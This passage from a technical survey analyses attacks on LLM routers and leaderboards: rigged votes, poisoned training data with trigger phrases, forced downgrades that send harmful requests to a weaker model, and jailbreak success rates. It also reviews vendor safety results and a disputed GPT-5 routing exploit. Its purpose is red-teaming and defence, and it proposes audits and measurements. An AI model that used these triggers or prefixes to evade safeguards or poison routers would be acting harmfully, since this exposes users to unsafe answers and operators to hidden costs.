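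Huang and colleagues also propose comparing each user's votes with those of ordinary users. An attacker can evade this test by voting on other models according to the public ranking, so they suggest publishing a slightly altered ranking to expose anyone who follows it. The leaderboard site already had bot protection and rate limits, and it was adding logins and reCAPTCHA after working with the researchers. Its operators knew of no real attempt to rig the leaderboard.

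Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found weaknesses in several of these defences. Their classifier tells many models apart, even on prompts it had not seen in training, so the estimate of $2.20 per prompt is too high for this kind of attacker. They vote on every pair, even those without the target, because the Bradley–Terry model behind the leaderboard links all the scores. In their simulation, 20,000 rigged votes raised a model by about 10 places on average, compared with 4 when the attacker voted only on pairs with the target.

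Detecting users who keep casting the same vote removed 80% of the simplest attacker's gain, but attackers can evade this check by voting randomly on the other pairs. Comparing voters with ordinary users caught one attack method, but the detection rate fell to 20% when about 20% of the attacker's votes were normal. Discarding votes for unlikely winners still left a gain of at least six places.

### From a leaderboard to a router

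A leaderboard records how often each model wins overall, while a router has to learn which queries the strong model wins on. An attacker could raise a model's rank without changing any routing decision, or plant a trigger in a router and leave the rankings the same.

The defences don't carry over either. Lin and colleagues' poisoned votes all record a win for the strong model, which is the expected result. The filter that Min and colleagues tested discards votes only when a clear favourite loses, so it would keep all the poisoned votes. A user who always prefers the stronger model would also look much like an ordinary voter.

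The leaderboard can affect a router indirectly. Ong and colleagues used leaderboard scores to decide which models counted as strong and which as weak, so a model whose score crossed a boundary could change groups or drop out of the data. Changing most of the training labels this way would take a lot of rigging.

Researchers have therefore rigged votes to move a simulated leaderboard and, separately, trained routers on edited data. No published experiment appears to combine the two by casting votes under a site's real rules and then measuring a router trained on the resulting data. A tester can treat poisoning through public votes as plausible but shouldn't quote the 98% figure as the risk to a deployed product.

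Buyers should be just as careful with rankings of the routers themselves. *RouteJudge* (2026), a platform that ranks routers by users' votes, had collected only 109 votes by June 8, 2026, and describes its results as preliminary. With so few votes, a few dozen rigged ones could probably change the ranking.

### When past decisions become training data

Even without an attacker, a router's own logs are incomplete training data because they record how the chosen model did on each query but not how the other model would have done. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) describes the resulting feedback loop. If the router wrongly sends one type of query to a model that handles it badly, the next training set contains few examples of that type succeeding on other models, which reinforces the mistake.

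An attacker could poison the data a router learns from by sending many simple queries of one type, each with a trigger that forces the strong model, and rating the answers highly. The log would then contain many successes for the strong model on that type and little evidence about the weak one. After retraining, the router might send other customers' queries of that type to the strong model, and the extra cost would continue after the attacker had left. If a product learns from users switching models, the attacker could use many accounts to ask easy questions and switch to the slower model each time.

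This argument has no experimental support. Elbakoury and colleagues note that all the routing systems they reviewed train on a fixed dataset. The descriptions of GPT-5's router and Max suggest that some products retrain on new data, but neither company publishes how much weight it gives a single user's behaviour. Max has competed under a codename in the mode where Arena collects votes. If Arena trains later versions of Max on those votes, Max's routing choices help produce its training data.

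The threshold can create a similar loop without any retraining. Suppose the operator regularly resets it on recent traffic so that a share ε of queries goes to the strong model. If an attacker sends a fraction a of that traffic, with triggers that score above every ordinary query, the share of ordinary queries that reach the strong model falls to

(ε − a) / (1 − a).

With ε = 50% and a = 10%, 44% of ordinary queries get the strong model. With ε = 10% and a = 5%, only about 5% do, so about half of the ordinary queries that used to get the strong model no longer do. The total bill looks normal because the strong model's share of all queries is back on target, but other customers get worse answers.

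### Checks for the router's owner

The owner should record each training example's source, account and date, along with the two models and their answers. Ong and colleagues left the answers out of their training data, which is reasonable for training, but without them nobody can later judge whether a vote was sensible. If the answers are kept, a reviewer or another model can judge a sample again. If one source turns out to be bad, the owner can remove its examples and retrain.

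The next step is to limit how much data each contributor can add. Huang and colleagues suggest basing the limit on the behaviour of ordinary users, for example their median number of votes. With a limit of 20 votes per account, an attacker would need 580 accounts to cast the 11,600 poisoned votes estimated above. In a company's own logs, the limit should apply to each paying customer as well as each login, since one customer can open many logins.

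The owner can also search the data for triggers. Lin and colleagues' attack puts the same invented phrase before every poisoned query and labels each one a win for the strong model. Counting how often each sequence of words occurs with each label would expose the phrase. Searching for near-identical queries with opposite labels would also find the poisoned copies if the originals are in the data, but a real attacker needn't submit the originals. Triggers with varied wording would be harder to catch, and Lin and colleagues tested only fixed phrases.

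Finally, the owner needs a held-out set of clean queries, labeled by trusted people, that no outside contributor can add to. After each retraining, the owner compares the old and new routers on this set query by query, because upgrades and downgrades can cancel out in an average. Training the router twice on the same data shows how many decisions change by chance. Elbakoury and colleagues recommend monitoring both quality and each model's share of traffic against such a sample, and warn that an average can hide serious harm to a small group, such as speakers of a minority language. If the set's mix of queries matches normal traffic, setting the threshold on it also prevents the threshold problem described above.

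A clean set can't reveal a backdoor on its own, because the router behaves normally until the trigger appears. So the owner should also take the phrases most strongly linked to wins for the strong model, put each one in front of easy queries from the clean set, and compare the upgrade rates of the old and new routers. Before releasing the new router, the owner should explain any phrase that raises the upgrade rate only on that router.

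A company that buys routing as a service can't inspect the training data, but it can ask the vendor whether that data includes customers' traffic or public votes, and under what limits. It can also send the same clean queries to the service every week and log which model answers each one. If the routing suddenly changes for one type of query, the company has reason to ask the vendor why, although new models or prices can also cause such a change.

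## Measuring what a forced downgrade does to quality and refusals

Most published attacks on routers push queries towards the strong model. Pushing them towards the weak model is harder on most of the open routers, and on one of these routers the triggers often push queries towards the strong model instead.

### Aiming the search at the weak model

Shafran and colleagues reran their search with one change, keeping the lowest-scoring variant in each round instead of the highest-scoring one. The table gives the downgrade rate, then the upgrade rate, in percent.

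| Router | MT-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 67 / 0 | 77 / 0 | 78 / 1 |
| BERT classifier | 29 / 0 | 50 / 0 | 80 / 0 |
| Similarity-weighted ranking | 24 / 0 | 9 / 8 | 48 / 4 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 1 / 24 | 5 / 55 | 4 / 21 |

When the same search targeted the strong model, it upgraded at least 73% of the weak-routed queries in every combination. Forced downgrades succeed on all three benchmarks only against the matrix factorization router.

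Shafran and colleagues conclude that, in most cases, most of the modified queries went to the weak model. That doesn't hold for similarity-weighted ranking, which normally sent 81% of the MT-Bench questions to the strong model, so a downgrade rate of 24% still leaves about 62% there. On MMLU, upgrades and downgrades nearly cancel out, and the strong-model share goes from 43% to about 44%. With the fine-tuned language model as the router on MT-Bench, the share rises from 57% to about 67%, so an attack meant to worsen the answers would have improved them.

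Zhang and colleagues ran the downgrade attack on GSM8K with triggers from the search and with readable triggers. They used the same models as in their upgrade tests: GPT-4o, which scored 58 on these problems, and Mixtral, which scored 14. The last column shows the score calculated from the measured weak-model share using the accuracy formula.

| Router (score before) | Trigger | Downgrade rate | Weak-model share | Score after | Formula |
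|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization (38) | search | 94.8% | 97.4% | 15.1 | 15.1 |
| | readable | 77.4% | 88.7% | 18.7 | 19.0 |
| BERT classifier (34) | search | 74.2% | 86.9% | 18.1 | 19.8 |
| | readable | 38.8% | 67.1% | 25.9 | 28.5 |
| Similarity-weighted ranking (38) | search | 71.4% | 85.4% | 21.5 | 20.4 |
| | readable | 17.8% | 56.6% | 35.0 | 33.1 |
| Fine-tuned language model (33) | search | 10.4% | 50.9% | 33.8 | 35.6 |
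| | readable | 29.8% | 64.9% | 25.7 | 29.4 |

The matrix factorization router is again the exception. One trigger makes it send nearly every maths problem to Mixtral, so the system does about as badly at maths as Mixtral alone. On the other two benchmarks, most of the downgrade rates that Zhang and colleagues measured were below 60%, though the rates for matrix factorization were all above 54%. When the router was a fine-tuned language model, the search triggers lowered the weak model's share of queries from 50% to 32.5% on MMLU and to 42.9% on MT-Bench.

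The formula is off by up to 3.7 points here, more than in the upgrade tests, and its errors depend on the router. It predicts a score of 36 for an even split between the models. The two routers that scored below 36 without an attack also score below the formula's prediction under attack. These routers are slightly worse than chance at giving each problem to a model that can solve it. That barely affects the score under an upgrade attack, which sends nearly every problem to one model, but most downgrade attacks leave the problems split between models.

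The quality gap between the two models limits how much a forced downgrade can hurt performance. Sending every GSM8K problem to Mixtral lowers the score by about 22 points compared with an even split between the models. On MMLU, where GPT-4o scores 73 and Mixtral 60, the drop is 6.5 points, and on MT-Bench it is about half a point out of ten. Testers therefore can't apply the loss measured on one benchmark to another, and a product whose two models do equally well on its own traffic would lose little quality from a downgrade.

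### Why some triggers backfire

Zhang and colleagues think the triggers themselves are the problem. The search produces strings of unrelated word fragments, and rare words and high perplexity make a query look more complex. Their measurements on the fine-tuned language model router fit this explanation. Triggers from the search and the gradient attack, chosen to lower the average GSM8K score, raised it by 0.5 and 1.4 percentage points, while the readable triggers lowered it by 6.9 points. Random strings had also upgraded many queries on this router.

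The explanation is incomplete. Random strings also upgrade queries on the other three routers, yet on GSM8K the search found strings that lowered those routers' scores and beat the readable triggers every time. Searching on an empty query doesn't explain the result either, because the gradient attack uses real questions and did no better on the fine-tuned language model. Perhaps a router that is itself a language model rates nearly any gibberish as difficult.

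Ordinary sentences downgrade more queries on this router than token strings found by search. Shafran and colleagues wrote or generated four instructions to push queries up to the stronger model, but these also pushed many down by accident. On average, the instructions downgraded 28% of the GSM8K problems that the fine-tuned language model had routed to the strong model, compared with 4% for the search designed to cause downgrades. Their average was also higher than the search's result on matrix factorization (100% against 78%) and similarity-weighted ranking (61% against 48%), but lower on the BERT classifier (54% against 80%). Four sentences are a small sample, but a downgrade test that uses only token strings could miss most of the weakness.

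GSM8K was the easiest benchmark to downgrade, and Zhang and colleagues speculate that hard queries are more susceptible. A simpler reason may be that the threshold, set at each benchmark's median score, was highest on GSM8K for three of the four routers. If a trigger lowers every query to roughly the same low score, more will fall below a high threshold than a low one. In a product with a single threshold set on chat, maths problems normally score well above it, so a trigger has to lower their scores further. The 94.8% may therefore overstate the danger to maths problems in such a product.

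### Harmful requests and the mixture formula

To measure refusals, Zhang and colleagues took 50 harmful requests from AdvBench and posed each one once directly and once with each of four published jailbreak methods, for a total of 250 prompts. A classifier from HarmBench, a test suite for harmful requests, judged the answers. Mixtral gave a harmful answer to 76% of the prompts and GPT-4o to 10.4%.

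Those two numbers nearly determine what the routed system does. For each prompt, let r be 1 if the router picks the weak model and 0 if it picks the strong one. Let h_w be 1 if the weak model would answer harmfully and h_s be 1 if the strong model would. The system's answer is harmful when r·h_w + (1 − r)·h_s equals 1. Now average over all prompts. If the router's choice has nothing to do with which model would comply, the average is

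J = p·J_w + (1 − p)·J_s,

where p is the weak-model share and J_w and J_s are the two models' own jailbreak success rates. If the choice does depend on it, the exact result has one more term, the covariance of r with h_w − h_s. This term is positive when the router tends to give the weak model the very requests on which it is the less safe of the two, and negative when it tends to keep those requests away from it. It vanishes when all prompts go to one model.

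At an even split, the formula gives 0.5 × 76 + 0.5 × 10.4 = 43.2%. The table shows the jailbreak success rates that Zhang and colleagues measured, with the formula's value in brackets.

| Router | No trigger | Search trigger | Readable trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 42.8% (43.2%) | 73.4% (73.5%) | 63.7% (63.7%) |
| Similarity-weighted ranking | 45.2% (43.5%) | 58.9% (58.0%) | 46.7% (45.4%) |
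| BERT classifier | 45.2% (43.2%) | 52.4% (50.7%) | 47.3% (45.8%) |
| Fine-tuned language model | 40.4% (43.2%) | 39.5% (41.8%) | 50.8% (54.4%) |

The formula's largest error is 3.6 points. With the matrix factorization router, the search trigger raised the weak-model share to 96.2%. At that share the formula predicts 73.5%, which is 0.1 points from the measured value. With the fine-tuned language model router, the search trigger moved prompts toward the stronger model, and the system became slightly safer.

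The formula could have been badly wrong, because a router that sends half of these prompts to Mixtral could produce any rate from about 26% to about 60%, depending on which half it picks. The minimum is 26% because Mixtral refuses only 60 of the 250 prompts, so it gives a harmful answer to at least 65 of any 125 it receives, which is 26% of the full set. All four routers produced rates within three points of 43%, so their scores contain almost no information about which requests are dangerous to send to the weak model. This isn't surprising, because they were built to estimate difficulty.

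The formula separates how far an attacker can move p from how much that shift changes the jailbreak success rate. An end-to-end jailbreak test measures only the combined effect. In this pool, each 10-point increase in weak-model share adds about 6.6 points to the jailbreak success rate. If the measured system rate differs from the formula's prediction by much more than sampling error, either the router sorts requests by risk or the trigger changed the models' answers as well as the routing.

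Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, use the same linearity to model an attacker who forces a fraction α of requests onto the cheap model. They trust only the results for α = 0 and α = 1, because they assume the attacker moves a random subset of requests, whereas a real attacker would choose which ones to move. As the covariance term also shows, the result of a partly successful attack could be better or worse than the formula suggests, depending on which requests moved. With full control, every request moves, so the attacker's selection has no effect.

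In tests by Zhang and colleagues, direct requests and those rewritten into short natural language were the easiest to move to a different model. Longer jailbreak templates were harder to move, and requests that one method wrapped in nested fictional scenes hardly moved at all on the BERT classifier and similarity-weighted ranking routers. The tester should therefore report p separately for plain and disguised requests, along with the two models' rates on each.

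### Where harmful requests go without an attack

The even split in these tests is artificial, because Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at the median score of the harmful prompts. The search trigger raised the matrix factorization router's weak-model share from that 50% to 96.2%. At the default threshold that Kassem and colleagues used, most AdvBench requests went to the weak model without any trigger, and the same router already sent 96% of them there. The attack would therefore change almost nothing on a product with that router and threshold.

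The median scores show the same pattern. With matrix factorization, the median is 0.103 for harmful prompts and 0.160 for MT-Bench chat questions, so a threshold of 0.160 would send half of the chat questions but well over half of the harmful prompts to the weak model. The same is true of the BERT classifier. With the fine-tuned language model, harmful prompts have the higher median, and similarity-weighted ranking scores the two sets almost identically.

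Kassem and colleagues also sent the plain requests through two commercial routers on Amazon Bedrock. Meta's router, choosing between Llama 3 8B and 70B, sent 69.3% to the larger model. Anthropic's, choosing between Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sent only 10% to Sonnet. (A single run of 50 requests can't produce 69.3%, so that figure must average several runs or come from a different number of prompts.) The 10% would indicate a safety problem only if Haiku refused much less often than Sonnet, and Kassem and colleagues didn't measure how often any of the four models complied.

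The open routers' preference for the weak model fits the earlier finding that they route by topic more than by difficulty. When Kassem and colleagues added words related to maths or coding to queries about writing, science or role-play that had gone to the weak model, an average of 98% switched to the strong one. Raising the matrix factorization router's threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 cut the share of MT-Bench maths questions sent to the strong model from 100% to 0%, so questions of quite different difficulty must have had similar scores. A harmful request in everyday prose contains nothing that looks like code or maths, so to such a router it resembles the writing tasks that go to the weak model.

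The routers' training data may add to this. Kassem and colleagues found very similar queries in that data for 45 of the 48 harmful requests that went to the weak model. One plausible explanation is that people who ask for something harmful probably prefer a weaker model that answers to a stronger one that refuses, and their votes train the router to treat the weaker model as good enough. The paper doesn't test this, and its discussion section states that the data resembling AdvBench mostly favour the strong model, which would imply the opposite. Anyone who trains a router on votes can check by counting how often refusals lose.

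A jailbreak can by itself narrow the gap in refusals between the models. When Kassem and colleagues rewrote harmful requests using human persuasion techniques, GPT-4o complied with 60% of them, up from none, while Mistral-7B still complied with all of them. The router's choice therefore mattered less, but only because GPT-4o had become less safe.

### The weakest-model claim

As p approaches 1, J approaches J_w, so an attacker who fully controls the routing faces only the weak model. In that case, Zhang and colleagues are right to conclude that a routed system's security ultimately depends on its weakest model. Their conclusion is wrong for average use, since at an even split their system answered 40% to 45% of the harmful prompts, compared with 76% for the weak model alone.

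Published triggers give full control of one of the four routers, matrix factorization, where the attacked system came within three points of Mixtral's own rate. On the other three, the best trigger left the system 17 to 25 points short of that rate. These figures are averages over ten triggers and 250 prompts, but an attacker needs only one request to go through, and can keep whichever trigger works if the reply names the model. A safety assessment should therefore use J_w for a determined user, and the mixture at the product's normal weak-model share for everyone else.

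More recently, Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested Claude Code and Codex, two coding tools in which a strong model can delegate reading to a cheaper one. They planted forged records among a set of files and asked 180 factual questions. The strong and cheaper models were Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra in Codex. The table shows how many questions each arrangement got wrong by relying on a forged record.

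| Tool and forgery | Strong model alone | Cheap model alone | Strong model delegating to the cheap one | Strong model delegating to a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, an archivist's note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, several documents at once | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, an archivist's note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

Wang and Mannby conclude that the weakest agent determines the safety of the whole system. The first and third rows support them, but in the second row the system fails on 42% of questions and the cheap model on 76%. The strong model, working only from a summary, therefore still corrected or avoided many of the errors. When a router chooses the weak model, the answer goes straight to the user without a second model reading it, so the conclusion fits routing better than delegation. The experiment measures belief in false records instead of refusals, so it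 doesn't show that delegation produces harmful answers at the cheap model's rate.

### Repeated tries across the pool

The claim understates the risk when a user can try the same request on more than one model. Two models rarely comply with exactly the same harmful requests, so the chance that at least one complies is usually higher than either model's own rate. For the pair that Zhang and colleagues tested, that chance is between 76%, if Mixtral complies with everything that GPT-4o does, and 86.4%, if they never comply with the same prompt. If the two models complied independently, it would be 78.5%.

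The difference can be larger when the models are closer in safety. Bhatti and Vaddina scored 44 models on 393 harmful requests and drew 200 random pairs from them. On average, a model in a pair gave a harmful answer to 33.2% of requests, the safer of the two to 21.6%, and both to the same request in 15.7% of cases. The less safe model therefore averaged 44.8%, and at least one of the two complied with 50.6%. A user who can reach both models can thus get harmful answers to about six percentage points more of the requests than a user who can reach only the less safe one.

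*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that even models trained with the same recipe differ in which prompts can jailbreak them, although its models had at most 1 billion parameters. So a prompt that fails on one model can work on another, even when both have the same average jailbreak success rate.

Repetition also weakens a router that sends few harmful requests to its weak model. If 10% go there and the router decides independently on each rewording, a user who tries ten wordings has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of reaching the weak model at least once. Real decisions aren't independent, because a router that relies on topic will tend to send all wordings of a request to the same model, whether strong or weak. A tester can measure the effect of repetition by sending several rewordings of each harmful request and counting the requests for which at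 least one wording reached the weak model.

Repeated tries on a single model also raise the attack success rate. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that success over repeated variations of a prompt doesn't follow a fixed power law, contrary to the usual assumption, so a team can't simply extrapolate from the first ten tries to a thousand.

### When the weak model is no less safe

The effect of a downgrade on refusals is proportional to J_w − J_s. If both models refuse about equally often, an attacker who fully controls the router gains little, and treating the downgrade as a safety bypass overstates the risk. Mixtral and Mistral-7B date from 2023, so results with them are weak evidence about a pool whose cheap model has had careful safety training.

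A low price is also a poor guide to safety. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) finds that vulnerability falls steeply with size within the Llama and Qwen families, but that Phi-3.5-mini and Mixtral do not follow this pattern. *JailBound* (2026) finds that the mid-sized models in the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma series were more vulnerable than both the smaller and the larger ones. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that, among eight configurations of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the share of safe answers under jailbreaks ranged from 21.7% for DeepSeek-7B-Chat to 86.5% for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

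Two of the models in that comparison ran both with and without a reasoning mode, and reasoning made them less safe. Qwen3-8B answered safely 75.6% of the time without it and 52.0% with it, and Pangu-Embedded-7B went from 84.3% to 42.1%. If a router chose between such modes, a trigger that forced the more expensive one would also weaken safety. Newer models aren't always safer. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) measured a one-shot persuasion attack that succeeded 0.42% of the time against Fable 5 but 7.63% against Fable 5.1. Testers should therefore measure J for each model in the pool and test both forced upgrades and forced downgrades.

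A weak model can also be too incapable to do much harm. According to *JailMeter* (2026), smaller models sometimes have lower jailbreak success rates because they lose track of complicated multi-step prompts and answer off topic or incoherently. Its judge counts an answer as harmful only if it is concrete and complete and meets the original request. A judge that counts any willing answer as harmful would rate the same small model as dangerous. Mixtral solved only 14 of the 100 maths problems in Zhang and colleagues' tests, so some of its harmful answers were probably wrong or useless, but a simple harmful-or-not label doesn't record whether an answer was usable.

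### Measuring the gap in a product's own pool

Estimating J_w and J_s requires jailbreak prompts as well as plain requests. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* finds that putting requests inside jailbreak templates raises every model's vulnerability by 1.7 to 2.9 on the log-odds scale. A model that complies with 5% of plain requests would then comply with 22% to 49% of the disguised ones. Two models that both refuse nearly all plain requests can therefore still differ widely under jailbreaks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) found that the average rate of unsafe answers across its systems rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under jailbreaks. The rise was about 21 points for the group it calls "Accessible", though that figure is preliminary and comes from a few systems. Three other systems, Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreak prompts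 than to the plain ones.

The judge also makes mistakes, and its error may be larger for the weak model. In a human audit of 500 answers from a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, *Escaping Alignment* found that 79% of those the HarmBench judge had flagged were harmful. Zhang and colleagues also used a HarmBench classifier. If its flags were wrong about as often on Mixtral, the real rate would be nearer 60% than 76%, before adding any harmful answers it missed. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* found that judges also agree less as the success rate rises, although the difference between small and large models remained after its checks. A team should have people read a sample of flagged and unflagged answers from each model and correct J_w and J_s separately.

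The 250 prompts in the mixture test come from only 50 distinct requests in five forms each. The five forms of one request are likely to succeed or fail together, so the results are more uncertain than they would be with 250 independent prompts. Several hundred distinct requests in a few forms each would be better than a few dozen in many forms.

Finally, the test set needs harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Bhatti and Vaddina found that the safest of their 44 models refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model. A pool can have a wide gap between J_w and J_s because its strong model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or because that model refuses too many requests of all kinds. In the second case, the operator could close the gap by making the weak model refuse as much, but ordinary users would then have more harmless requests refused.

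## Judging the safety of products that route, from GPT-5 onward

An outside assessor usually can't choose the models in a product's pool or read its router's decisions, so the evidence is limited to what the developer publishes and what the assessor can infer from the product's answers. GPT-5 is a useful case because OpenAI described its router and published safety results for the models behind it, then replaced those models within about six months.

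### How OpenAI described the router

According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5*, published at launch on August 7, 2025, ChatGPT had a fast, efficient model for most questions, a reasoning model called GPT-5 thinking for harder ones, and a router that chose between them. Once a user reached a usage limit, ChatGPT switched to a mini version of each model. That made four models, plus GPT-5 pro, which was only for Pro subscribers.

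The router considered the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needed and the user's explicit intent. The last of these let users influence the routing by design. Paying users could select the reasoning model from a menu or ask for careful thought in the prompt, and OpenAI presented both as ways to make sure the model reasoned.

A test of control plane integrity must therefore start with what the developer allows. Wording that moves a question up to the reasoning model isn't an attack on this product, and the usage limits cap its cost. Wording that sends a question to the fast model is harmless if the user only wants a quick answer. It becomes a safety problem if the fast model answers harmful requests that the reasoning model would have refused, so the assessor needs results for both models.

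The usage limits are a second path to a weaker model. A free user who sent enough messages got GPT-5 mini whatever the router decided, so an attacker could reach it just by sending messages until the limit. A safety assessment of only the two main models would not cover GPT-5 mini, even though the heaviest free users ended up with it.

Some safeguards may also depend on which model answers. As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5 thinking as highly capable in biology and chemistry, and described protections for it that included always-on classifiers. The launch post describes these protections only for that model. If they didn't cover the fast model, a request routed there would have bypassed them, although it would also have reached a less capable model.

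### The safety results for each model

Most of the safety figures in the launch post concern the reasoning model, even though the fast model answered most questions. For example, OpenAI reports that 2.1% of GPT-5's reasoning responses were deceptive, compared with 4.8% for o3, an earlier reasoning model. These figures don't show how the fast model behaved.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August 15 version of the fast model, by then called GPT-5 Instant, with an update that OpenAI released on October 3 after working with more than 170 mental health experts. The table converts the published scores into the share of unsafe answers.

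| Test | August 15 version | October 3 version |
|---|---|---|
| Hard conversations: signs of delusions, psychosis or mania | 72.7% | 7.4% |
| Hard conversations: emotional dependence on ChatGPT | 49.3% | 2.4% |
| Hard conversations: self-harm instructions | 19.5% | 11.0% |
| Hard conversations: extremism | 6.7% | 7.5% |
| Jailbreaks: non-violent crime | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Jailbreaks: violence | 5.8% | 3.2% |
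| Jailbreaks: sexual content | 4.6% | 3.1% |
| Jailbreaks: abuse, disinformation and hate | 3.3% | 1.9% |

OpenAI built the hard conversations around cases that its models handled badly, so failure rates are far higher than in ordinary use. The changes in those rates are still informative. In seven weeks, the model that answered most questions became much safer for users in distress and somewhat harder to jailbreak, so an August assessment of ChatGPT would have been out of date by October.

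The addendum covers only the default model, so it doesn't show how much an attacker could gain by forcing a downgrade. Measuring that requires both models' results on the same prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) covers the next pair of models, but its commentary mainly compares each one with its own predecessor. On the hard mental health conversations, the new Instant did slightly worse than the October version, while the new Thinking did better than the old one. Thinking did slightly worse on harassment, hateful language and sexual content. Under jailbreaks, Instant improved and Thinking was about the same. The gap between the two models can therefore change with every release, and in different directions for different kinds of harm.

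OpenAI also measured live conversations while testing the new models on some of its users. On emotional dependence, Thinking scored slightly worse than its predecessor on the hard conversations but better in live use, a result in which OpenAI had high statistical confidence. Both results can be true because the hard conversations are usually very long and contain bad replies from earlier models. But most of the live measurements had wide error bars, because undesired responses were very rare and the test groups were small. In its commentary, OpenAI discusses results for Instant and Thinking separately but none for Auto, the setting in which the router chooses the model.

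### What became of the router

GPT-5's router drew a user backlash within a week of launch (Goldman, 2025, *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*). OpenAI kept routing in GPT-5.1 Auto in November 2025, but it also let GPT-5.1 Instant decide when to think before answering. This moved part of the decision from the router into the model, a step toward the single model that OpenAI had said at launch it planned to build.

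On December 11, 2025, OpenAI announced in its release notes that it was ending automatic switching to reasoning for free users and subscribers to Go, the cheapest plan, who would now get GPT-5.2 Instant by default. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes the change to cost, while The Decoder stresses that people expect faster to mean better. The change also removes the threat of a forced downgrade for these users, because their requests already go to the fast model, so the safety results that matter for them are Instant's own.

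OpenAI scheduled GPT-5 Instant and GPT-5 Thinking for removal from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). Later versions, including GPT-5.5, kept automatic switching, but anyone who repeats an attack on the GPT-5 router in ChatGPT is now testing different models.

### The PROMISQROUTE claim

Twelve days after the launch, a security company claimed that users could get around GPT-5's safety training by manipulating the router. In Adversa AI's *PROMISQROUTE*, the argument is that a few ordinary words before a harmful request make the router choose a weaker model, which then complies. Adversa AI sells security services, so it gains from alarm about new vulnerabilities. That is a reason to look closely at its evidence, which consists of a handful of attempts:

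1. A known jailbreak worked on GPT-5's default setting, over two turns.
2. An easier harmful question also worked.
3. A request that named an older model, GPT-4o, worked. The same request naming the reasoning model met a refusal.
4. A more complex jailbreak failed on the default setting. With a short prefix written to influence the router, it worked, and the answer came almost at once.
5. With the reasoning model selected by hand, ChatGPT refused after almost a minute.
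6. A simpler prefix also worked.

Adversa AI inferred which model had answered from refusals, harmful answers and response times. It concedes that a smaller GPT-5 model, rather than GPT-4o, may have answered in the third test. A GPT-5 model is much more likely, since OpenAI's launch post describes GPT-5 as replacing GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

Speed is reasonable evidence that the reasoning model didn't answer the fourth request. But, as with the R2A suffix, the prefix may have changed the answer without changing which model answered. Chance could also explain the results. Adversa AI began to suspect routing because similar prompts were refused only some of the time, but a single model that samples its answers can do that too. The post gives no count of repeated attempts. If a jailbreak works half the time on one model, the sequence of refusal, success and refusal in the fourth and fifth tests will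 occur one time in eight.

As with R2A, it would help to run the complex jailbreak in the fast mode, perhaps twenty times with the prefix and twenty times without. If the fast model complied without the prefix, the prefix probably worked by getting the request routed to that model. If it complied only with the prefix, the prefix was itself part of the jailbreak, and the router may not have been involved.

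The post also states that the weaker model lacks safety training. The addendum's figures contradict this for GPT-5 Instant, whose August version answered 92.6% to 96.7% of jailbreak prompts safely, depending on the topic. Those prompts used published jailbreaks, and Adversa AI's own jailbreaks may have worked better. An attacker needs only one success, so a model that fails 7% of the time is still a useful target.

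Adversa AI's summary puts the savings from "secret routing" at $1.86 billion a year, an estimate based on other estimates. It assumes a billion requests a day and compares a guessed mix of models with sending every request to GPT-5 at its highest reasoning effort, which OpenAI never offered to do. Adversa AI calls these numbers "very high level estimations" and warns readers not to take them as ground truth. They are also inconsistent, since the listed prices and shares give a cost of about $0.58 million a day, while the post states $0.85 million to $1.2 million.

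OpenAI doesn't appear to have replied publicly, and no independent group appears to have repeated the tests. The mechanism is plausible because the router took account of what users said they wanted. The R2A test on GPT-5 is weak evidence that added text could push the router the other way, towards more reasoning. But the post only establishes that some jailbreaks worked on ChatGPT in August 2025. It doesn't show how often a prefix changed which model answered, or how much that raised the jailbreak success rate.

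### When risk decides the model

Some products use routing as a safety measure. The router estimates how risky a request is, then blocks it or sends it to a model that handles it better. In the GPT-5.1 addendum, OpenAI names "routing to specific safer models" as a step it could take if live measurements showed too many bad responses to people in distress. The vLLM Semantic Router, an open-source project that Bhatti and Vaddina cite, runs classifiers for jailbreaks and personal data on each request before it selects a model.

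An attacker facing a cost router wants to reach a particular model, while one facing a safety router wants the request to look harmless so that it stays with the default model. A successful attack on a safety router doesn't raise the bill or noticeably shift each model's share of traffic. An attacker who avoids the flag faces only the default model, just as a forced downgrade leaves only the weak one, so the default model's own jailbreak success rate is the figure to plan for.

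An attacker may sometimes want to set off the flag. If flagged conversations go to an expensive reasoning model, a user could get that model by imitating the kind of conversation that gets flagged. If they go to a more evasive model, someone who can insert text into another person's request could make that person's answers worse. Nobody appears to have measured either attack.

False alarms are a problem even without an attacker, because sensitive conversations are rare. Suppose one conversation in a thousand is sensitive, and the flag catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million conversations, it would flag 900 sensitive ones and 9,990 ordinary ones, so about eleven in twelve reroutes would be unnecessary.

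### How unfamiliar requests change the verdict

A safety router has to do better than the safest single model, because a team could send every request to that model instead. Researchers often identify the safest model from the test results, but an operator has to choose it before the requests arrive. Bhatti and Vaddina measured how much this difference matters.

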